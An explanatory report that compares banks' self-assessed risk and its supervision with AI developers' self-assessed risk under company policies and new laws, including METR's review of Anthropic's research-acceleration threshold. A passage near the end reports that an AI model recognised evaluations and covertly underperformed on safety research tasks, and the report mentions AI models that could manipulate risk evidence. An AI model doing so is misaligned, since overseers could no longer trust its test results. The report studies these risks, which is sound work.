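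Since 2020, the result has set part of each large US bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the hypothetical recession and its planned dividends for a year equal 0.5%, it must hold a buffer of 4 percentage points above the minimum. The bank can't lower the buffer by changing its own risk model.

A bank can, however, change its assets to suit the Federal Reserve's model. If that model underestimates the losses on some kind of loan, every bank has a reason to make more of those loans. When the Federal Reserve declined in 2017 to publish its models in full, it warned that full publication might lead banks to hold more similar assets and copy its methods, creating a "model monoculture." The critics of 2001 had feared that banks' own risk models would have a similar effect, and an official model could make banks even more alike.

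Before the crisis, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies, wrote its full stress-test model into a public rule. The model failed in much the same way as the banks' models did. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the model's estimates while the rule was in force and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both faults led the model to underestimate losses badly, and the government took control of the companies in September 2008.

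Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't find errors in a model they can't see, and banks can't plan for a requirement that changes unpredictably. Bank associations sued in December 2024 for more say in the tests. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited public comment on the models. Under the proposed timetable, the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final ones by 15 February and full model documentation by 15 May (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

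The Federal Reserve adopted the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, it will also average each bank's last two stress test results (Bao 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). It expects the changes to cut yearly swings in requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging also makes the requirement respond more slowly when a bank becomes riskier. If a bank's result worsens from 3% to 5%, its buffer rises only to 4% in the first year.

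The lone dissenter, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would considerably weaken the tests and leave banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, would stop using the tests to set capital. Bao reports that Appel wants supervisors to use them flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would find it harder to prepare for such tests, but the results would matter only if supervisors acted on them, which they often failed to do before 2008.

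### The SEC's rule after the program

The SEC stopped supervising investment-bank groups in 2008 but kept the capital method it had offered them. Large broker-dealers can still use their own risk models instead of fixed haircuts if the SEC approves. The Federal Reserve now supervises the groups that own the largest of these broker-dealers. In June 2019 the SEC raised the minimum capital for broker-dealers that use their own models, as part of new rules for firms that deal in certain swaps, a kind of derivative.

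| Measure | 2004 rule | After the 2019 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tentative net capital | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Minimum net capital | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Early warning level for tentative net capital | $5 billion | $6 billion |

These amounts are still the same for firms of every size, but the SEC also made part of the net capital requirement grow with the risk of a firm's swaps business.

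### The rules in December 2026

The United States, Britain and the EU agreed to the same Basel standards but are applying them differently.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own estimates for loans | Allowed alongside a standard calculation; regulators propose to end them | Allowed, with the new limits from January 2027 | Allowed, with the new limits since January 2025 |
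| Output floor | Not in the current proposal | 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| New trading-book rules | Proposed | January 2027, but January 2028 for banks' own models | Capital relief for three years from 2027 |

The largest US banks already calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own estimates and once with standard weights, and must meet the stricter result. For loans, this works like an output floor of 100%. In July 2023 regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements at the affected groups by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). A 2024 plan reduced the increase to 9% for the largest groups. Banks opposed both, and new proposals replaced the 2023 version in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel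 Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

The March plan would limit risk models more but require less capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks with at least $700 billion of assets, and some smaller international ones, would no longer use their own models for loans or operational risk. They would make one calculation with standard weights that vary more with risk, for example with the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value. Banks could keep their own models for trading but would use expected shortfall instead of VaR. The weight on a company loan would depend on its "assessed creditworthiness," so if banks do the assessing, their judgment would still affect the capital requirement.

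The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) predicts that requirements will fall modestly for large banks and somewhat more for smaller ones, leaving capital well above its pre-crisis level. The credit rating agency Fitch expected no sharp drop soon but warned, in remarks quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*, that easing stress tests, leverage rules and risk-based rules together could wear down banks' buffers. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month.

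In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020, but their buffers stayed the same.

American delay has slowed other jurisdictions. Britain postponed its whole package to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. The EU had already put off its trading-book rules twice when the European Commission announced a further three-year delay in June 2026, again to wait for the United States and Britain, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). Alves (2026), in *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado para travar desvantagem*, explains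 that the framework stays in place, but that for three years the measure will keep it from suddenly raising European banks' capital requirements while their foreign competitors have yet to apply it.

The permanent version was still undecided in early December. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that the Commission would probably drop a planned discount for banks using the standard method, while dealers wanted more credit for spreading their risks across different markets. The EU also has to decide what to do about its output floor now that the United States has rejected one (Wilkes, 2026, *Europe's next chore*). The American plan would be stricter than a floor for loans, because it allows no internal models, but it would let US banks keep their own models for trading without the 72.5% minimum that European banks will face.

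## How AI developers assess their own risk under company policies and new laws

Most bank regulators now compare a bank's own risk estimates with a standard calculation. No such calculation exists for the dangers of AI, so AI developers rely on self-assessment, judging for themselves how dangerous their models are and whether their safeguards are adequate. The leading companies began publishing policies for these assessments in 2023. Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made parts of the practice mandatory.

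### From a list of dangers to a published report

A developer first decides which dangers to look for. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, has thresholds for four kinds of AI model: those that help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, those that help well-funded teams make new ones, those that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and those that automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI models that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

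The developer then sets a threshold for each danger, the level of ability at which it plans to do more. For automated research, whether a company has crossed its threshold depends heavily on the wording. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which its AI models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or at which AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI has a lower threshold, roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a good engineer as an assistant, and a higher one, which requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the speed of 2024. Google DeepMind's lowest threshold requires progress substantially faster than in the past, but gives no number. A company progressing at three times the old speed because of automation would be over Anthropic's threshold and probably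 under OpenAI's higher one, but would have to judge for itself whether the change was substantial enough to cross Google DeepMind's.

The developer's own staff design and run most of the tests. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. In October 2024 it switched to arguing that each AI model was far enough below the threshold, because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks. Such tests also go out of date quickly. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's AI models had reached the top of its best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026. But without fixed tests, a company can choose which evidence to rely on after it has seen the results.

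Executives then decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who administers the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They afterwards tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only if the company is relying heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, management decides and a board committee oversees the process.

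Anthropic's policy on safeguards used to be stricter, at least on paper. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, it recommends that every developer be able to stop even teams backed by leading states from stealing its models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research towards that level of security.

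The company still commits to delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. OpenAI's framework likewise lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous AI model without comparable ones. The worry about competition is serious, but these policies make each company's safeguards depend partly on how it judges its rivals.

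Finally, the developer publishes its conclusions. Anthropic issues a system card with each major AI model and a longer risk report every three to six months. It can redact trade secrets and other sensitive material but must disclose that it has done so. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers an AI model over the automated-research threshold and the redactions leave readers unable to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether those conditions hold, although the trust can also ask for a review at any time.

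The company also grades whether it has met its own safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal of finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty program. Anthropic built an automated system, compared its findings with the outsiders', and marked the goal as complete in October. A measurable goal with a deadline is better than a vague promise, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

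### What the laws require

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The laws adopted much of the companies' approach, including letting developers define their own thresholds.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds, test their AI models and judge their safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI model without meaningful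 human oversight, or an AI model escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, or how likely the harm must be before a developer has to stop.

Before releasing a new AI model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the published framework. However, a false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so a developer that carefully but wrongly concludes that its model is safe has not broken this rule. The maximum fine is also only 0.2% of the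 annual revenue of the smallest company with these duties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of an AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state challenge a developer's conclusion in court. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office to oversee developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office has already opened registration, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

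Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), also resembles California's law. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors can examine records that the public never sees. How much that helps depends on whether they judge a developer's tests to be adequate or only confirm that it ran the tests it promised.

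The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

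| Rules | Who writes the standard | Who measures | Who checks | What follows from a bad result | Terms the developer interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Developer | Developer | Evaluators it invites | Developer chooses safeguards or delay | Thresholds, adequate safeguards, competitors' progress |
| California SB 53 | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer | Attorney general, after a suspected violation | No set response to high risk; fines of up to $1 million for violations | Thresholds, adequate safeguards |
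| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Developer | New state office | Much as in California; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Much as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Auditor reports its findings | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code | Act sets general duties; Code adds detail; developer sets risk levels | Developer, often with outside evaluators | AI Office | Commission can require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the AI model, and impose fines | Acceptable risk, adequate safeguards |

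The European Commission is the only public body in the table that can reject a developer's assessment and take an AI model off the market. It can test the AI model or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the AI model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve AI models before release, and it has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026. The three state laws require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but none requires an official to agree that an AI model is safe before it is released.

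The company policies remain voluntary. California can enforce the framework that a developer publishes under SB 53, but Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily break the law. A developer can also rewrite the framework it publishes under SB 53, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy four times between April and July 2026.

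### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already found problems with Anthropic's self-assessment in the spring. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR (2026) agreed but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how its AI models were used, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the AI model could not automate research in key fields.

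Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers much more ground and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the section on misaligned AI models. The report also contains at least one admission against Anthropic's interest, noted in the August blog post, that one of its safety filters had an eleven-month gap the company had previously missed.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. For the section on automated research, METR's evaluators had desks, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees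 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index combining scores on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely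 to the tests.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls inside the interval, so the index can't show whether the company has reached it. Anthropic counts progress as doubled if one year brings what two years used to bring. In its example, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement, so doubled progress means achieving that in one year.

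Under the policy, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it, and Anthropic has to judge how much is substantial. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

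In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistants don't directly increase, so doubling it through better methods alone would mean finding those methods about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of research work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal AI models speed up their work about twelvefold. By those figures, if Anthropic had defined its threshold as a doubling of researchers' productivity, it would have crossed that threshold long before November.

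Anthropic changed the definition on 8 July, a week before the date on which METR later judged that the company might already have crossed the threshold. The change addressed cases where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down. Suppose AI models used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help. If AI brings the pace back to 10, it has doubled what the pace would otherwise have been. Under the July wording, this does not count, because models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace is not good evidence of that. The company published the change and its reasons, but it is awkward for a company to narrow a threshold just before deciding whether it has crossed it.

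### "Less than a factor of 2"

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

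The public wording was true but not very informative, because it would have been equally true of 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the AI models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, which is a criticism more of how Anthropic described its estimate than of the estimate itself. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

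Readers can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future AI models, METR's analysis of what might slow progress, and much of its case that AI is causing the acceleration. METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

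Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a real safety concern, because faster progress elsewhere would leave everyone less time to prepare, but it is also a commercial one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the investigation at all. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, so METR could not simply insist on publishing more.

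At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and over about two weeks it changed its position in documents for investors.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic's first public share filing | Might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | May soon meet the threshold; has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
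| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Progress about twice as fast; Anthropic may have crossed the threshold by mid-July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This AI model has not met the threshold, though the judgment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met |

The last two statements can both be true. In the filing, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current AI models. The policy allows this, because either observing or expecting a doubling meets the threshold. Acting on expectations makes sense because, by the time test scores confirm that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished.

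Expectations are harder for outsiders to check than test scores. The filing doesn't identify the future AI models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when, and the forecasts METR saw are redacted. Cotra, working only from public information, thought the observed acceleration already met the threshold. Anthropic may have changed its position because of METR's findings or because of its own newer data, and the timing fits both.

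Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the decision became public through an investor filing. Companies are legally liable for material misstatements in such filings, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to be exact about the threshold. Its voluntary policy alone did not give it that reason.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. It plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI models, assess Claude's behaviour systematically and pursue its security research. It also plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, but the policy's firm minimum requires this only when a report covers an AI model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not. The Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job includes interpreting the policy, may have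 to decide whether meeting the threshold on the basis of an expectation triggers the requirement.

The policy also warns that, at this stage, developers may rely on AI models for much of the research behind their risk assessments, and that those models may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of proof for the whole industry, but commits itself only to its narrower plan.

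### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An outside evaluator also depends on employees who can speak to it freely. On 9 October 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

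OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

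The accounts conflict over motive but may agree on some of the facts. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something important about safety. OpenAI has good reasons to control who shares its secrets and how. But if Korbak's account is right, the dispute was at least partly about how an employee whose job included dealing with an outside evaluator did that part of the job. Without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised, an outsider can't say whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being candid.

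Even if OpenAI acted properly, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. An evaluator could then receive every document it asks for and still not hear which tests the staff distrust.

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53's rules or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR.

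## What the bank cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

AI developers build their own measures of danger, as the banks did, and a public authority has to decide how far to trust those measures. But the bank cases went wrong in different ways, so they offer different lessons for AI.

| Case | Who built the measure | Who checked it | What depended on it | Could the firm leave its supervisor? | What went wrong |
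|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, to 2007 | The bank | Swiss Federal Banking Commission | Capital for trading | No | VaR treated super senior CDOs as nearly riskless |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | The bank | FSA | Capital for mortgages | No | Ratings did not cover funding, and arrears figures were false |
| German banks, 2008 to 2012 | 45 large banks | German supervisors | Capital for loans | No | Estimates of default were too low, mostly where that saved capital |
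| JPMorgan, 2012 | The office whose risk it measured | A review group in the bank, and a resident supervisor | The traders' risk limit | No | A new risk model halved VaR, and the traders kept buying |
| Bear Stearns, 2005 to 2008 | The firm | SEC | Capital and liquidity | Yes | VaR left out mortgage spreads, and secured lenders ran |
| Lehman Brothers, 2006 to 2008 | The firm | SEC, later with the New York Fed | Capital, liquidity and the firm's own limits | Yes | Lehman broke its limits and counted pledged assets as cash |

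### Four different failures

Even if everyone at UBS had been honest, VaR on the super senior CDOs would still have been tiny, because the price history behind it contained no collapse. UBS is the clearest case of a measure that omitted the decisive risk. Northern Rock's ratings also omitted it, because they ignored the bank's funding.

The SEC made a similar mistake in judging itself. It had published criteria for the success of the CSE program, and its Office of Inspector General thought the program might well have met them. None of the criteria concerned the failure of a firm or the damage a failure would do to the financial system.

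A separate problem is that banks have an incentive to understate their risk. The German loan data are the best evidence that some did, because honest error can't easily explain why banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. JPMorgan is a more doubtful example. Exceeding the limit gave its staff a reason to want a lower VaR, but the spreadsheet error looks like carelessness.

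Lehman is the clearest case of a warning that no one acted on. The firm's figures correctly showed that it was over its limits, and the SEC received them every month, so a better risk model would have changed very little.

A supervisor can lack staff, clear legal power, or both. The SEC lacked both in the CSE program. The FSA had full power over Northern Rock but held only eight meetings with it in 32 months. The SEC also ran a program that required certain broker-dealers to file reports about risks in their wider groups. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that nearly a third of the firms had not filed and that the SEC had not made them do so. SEC staff closely examined the filings of only six of the 146 firms.

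Bear Stearns is the most famous case, but it suffered from three of these failures at once: its VaR had a gap, the monitors saw its mortgage holdings grow and did not stop the growth, and only three people watched the firm. This makes it one of the least useful cases for telling the causes apart.

### Was this regulatory capture?

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026) describes capture as the process by which concentrated industries lobby, hire former regulators and shape the wording of rules. People also use the word for any supervisor that turns out to have been too lenient. But the remedy depends on whether the supervisor was lenient because it served the firms' interests, relied on their information, shared their assumptions or lacked the authority to be strict.

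The strongest evidence that officials served the firms' interests comes from the writing of the rules. Most of the comment letters on the SEC's 2004 rule came from the industry, and the SEC granted many of the requests for easier terms. But in return, the firms accepted a liquidity requirement and supervision of their whole groups.

There is less evidence of this motive in day-to-day supervision. The auditors knew of one occasion when a CSE firm breached, or was likely to breach, the 10% capital standard, and they thought the SEC's staff had responded to it reasonably. Their audit documents a lot of inaction but doesn't attribute it to jobs or favours.

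Supervisors depended on the firms for information. The FSA relied on Northern Rock's false arrears figures, and the SEC did not know about Repo 105. But supervisors had access to some of the most important facts. Northern Rock's published accounts showed its dependence on wholesale funding, and the SEC knew in June 2008 that Lehman was counting the Citibank deposit as available cash.

Shared assumptions explain more of these failures than bankers misleading their regulators. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote its own stress-test model and still assumed too mild a fall in house prices, so it would have been wrong even if no banker had misled it. Officials can absorb an industry's outlook through daily contact, which some writers call cultural capture. But investors, rating agencies and UBS's own traders also believed that AAA mortgage securities were safe, so the simpler explanation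 seems to be that nearly everyone was wrong about mortgages.

The lack of legal authority was a factor only in the SEC's case. When the SEC closed the program, Cox said the firms' freedom to withdraw had "diminished" its "perceived mandate." The word "perceived" matters because his staff believed they could order a firm to raise capital. Bank supervisors had clear mandates but also let known weaknesses continue.

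None of this explains Lehman very well. The SEC already had the information it needed to see that the firm had broken a promise, and it did not need a view on house prices to see it. It deferred to Lehman's judgment about the firm's own limits. That deference is the closest thing to regulatory capture in the supervision of these firms, although officials who trusted a successful firm would have behaved the same way.

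### What tests of AI models might leave out

An AI developer chooses which dangers to look for, which tests to run and where to set the threshold. UBS had similar freedom when it chose the price history for its CDOs. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* points out that finance and tech both rely on opaque mathematical models, which the executives who use them barely understand and boards and regulators understand even less.

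But banks had years of data on losses, and they measured every loss in money. A $5 million loss on a loan and a $5 million loss on a bond reduce capital by the same amount. AI risks have no common unit. If an AI model improves at biology and gets worse at hacking, no one can calculate whether it has become more dangerous overall. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. INSEAD Knowledge warns that AI versions of finance's risk measures could miss crucial dangers for this reason.

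The banks' advantage in having data was smaller than it looks, because UBS relied on five calm years of AAA prices and got a precise risk figure that was badly wrong. Having no data at all at least makes it harder to be confident in a number. AI developers also have one advantage over banks, because many of their tests can be repeated. An outside evaluator with enough access can rerun a test, whereas a bank supervisor could not create a housing crash to check whether a rating was right.

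Repeating a test helps only if the AI model behaves in the test as it would in use. An inspection doesn't change how often mortgages default, but an AI model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell when it is being evaluated, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less useful. OpenAI also found in November 2026 that Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. A low score can therefore result from low ability or low effort, and an outsider who repeats the test may get the same misleading result.

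### When a developer would gain from a lower estimate

Under Basel II, a bank that lowered its estimate of default risk could almost always hold less capital. Most AI rules don't adjust requirements so gradually. A developer that lowers its estimate of a danger from "moderate" to "fairly low" usually faces the same requirements as before, unless the change takes it across a threshold.

Near a threshold, the incentive to shade results can be very large. Suppose an AI model would earn $20 million a day, and crossing the threshold would delay its release by 30 days for more work on safeguards. A result just under the threshold is then worth $600 million. If developers shade their results, the effect should appear mainly in close cases. The German researchers could look for such a pattern in hundreds of thousands of loan observations. Developers release only a few major AI models a year, so the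 same kind of proof may never be available.

A company loses more from a delay when it has competitors. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that competition is preventing AI safety. A summary of the same proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, explains that a company that invests more in safety releases its AI models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would fund the next ones. It adds that OpenAI responded to this pressure by spending less time on safety testing before release. Lehman had the same kind of reason for ignoring its limit on single deals, because keeping to the limit meant losing profitable business.

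A bank gained nothing by reporting a high VaR, but an AI developer may attract customers and investors by showing that its model is very capable. The direction of any bias is therefore harder to predict than it was at the banks. This incentive does little to make reports about safeguards more reliable, because no developer gains by announcing that its safeguards are weak.

Supervisors can't rely on investors to correct the estimates either. A bank's lenders lose money if it fails, and they charge it more when they get worried, as Bear Stearns found. Mehta notes that AI developers have no counterparties who continually reprice their risk in this way. Even if a developer's shares are publicly traded, their price depends on what shareholders might lose, which could be far less than the harm to everyone else.

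### Less room for error

Capital absorbs a bank's first losses, so a supervisor who has misjudged the risks still has time to step in before disaster. Once capital runs out, a central bank can lend, as the Federal Reserve did for Bear Stearns. Mehta points out that no equivalent rescue exists once a misaligned AI system has spread.

Developers have some partial substitutes. They can release an AI model to a few customers first, watch how people use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This works while the harm is still small and the developer still controls the model. Withdrawing a model can't undo deaths it has already caused, and no one can recall a model that a thief has copied.

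AI supervisors would also have little time to act. The SEC learned in October 2007 that Lehman was over its limit, and Lehman went bankrupt eleven months later. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, so a response that took eleven months could come after several newer models had been released. According to INSEAD Knowledge, banks must be able to survive a crisis for 30 days, but a serious AI crisis would allow at most one day to respond.

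Developers can also move a threshold as they approach it, as Lehman did with its limits. Anthropic narrowed one threshold four months before announcing that it had met it, but unlike Lehman, Anthropic published the change. That threshold does not require a pause, so an outsider who notices a breach has no agreed response to demand.

### Power without a routine

The SEC had a routine for supervising investment banks but was unsure of its power to enforce it. The US government, by contrast, has recently shown that it can stop an AI model, but it has no regular process for deciding when it should. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released an AI model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal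 negotiations.

It also lacks expertise. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the dangers of advanced AI models or judging developers' safeguards, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Much of the evidence is also private. When METR investigated Anthropic, it could not publish most of what it found most informative.

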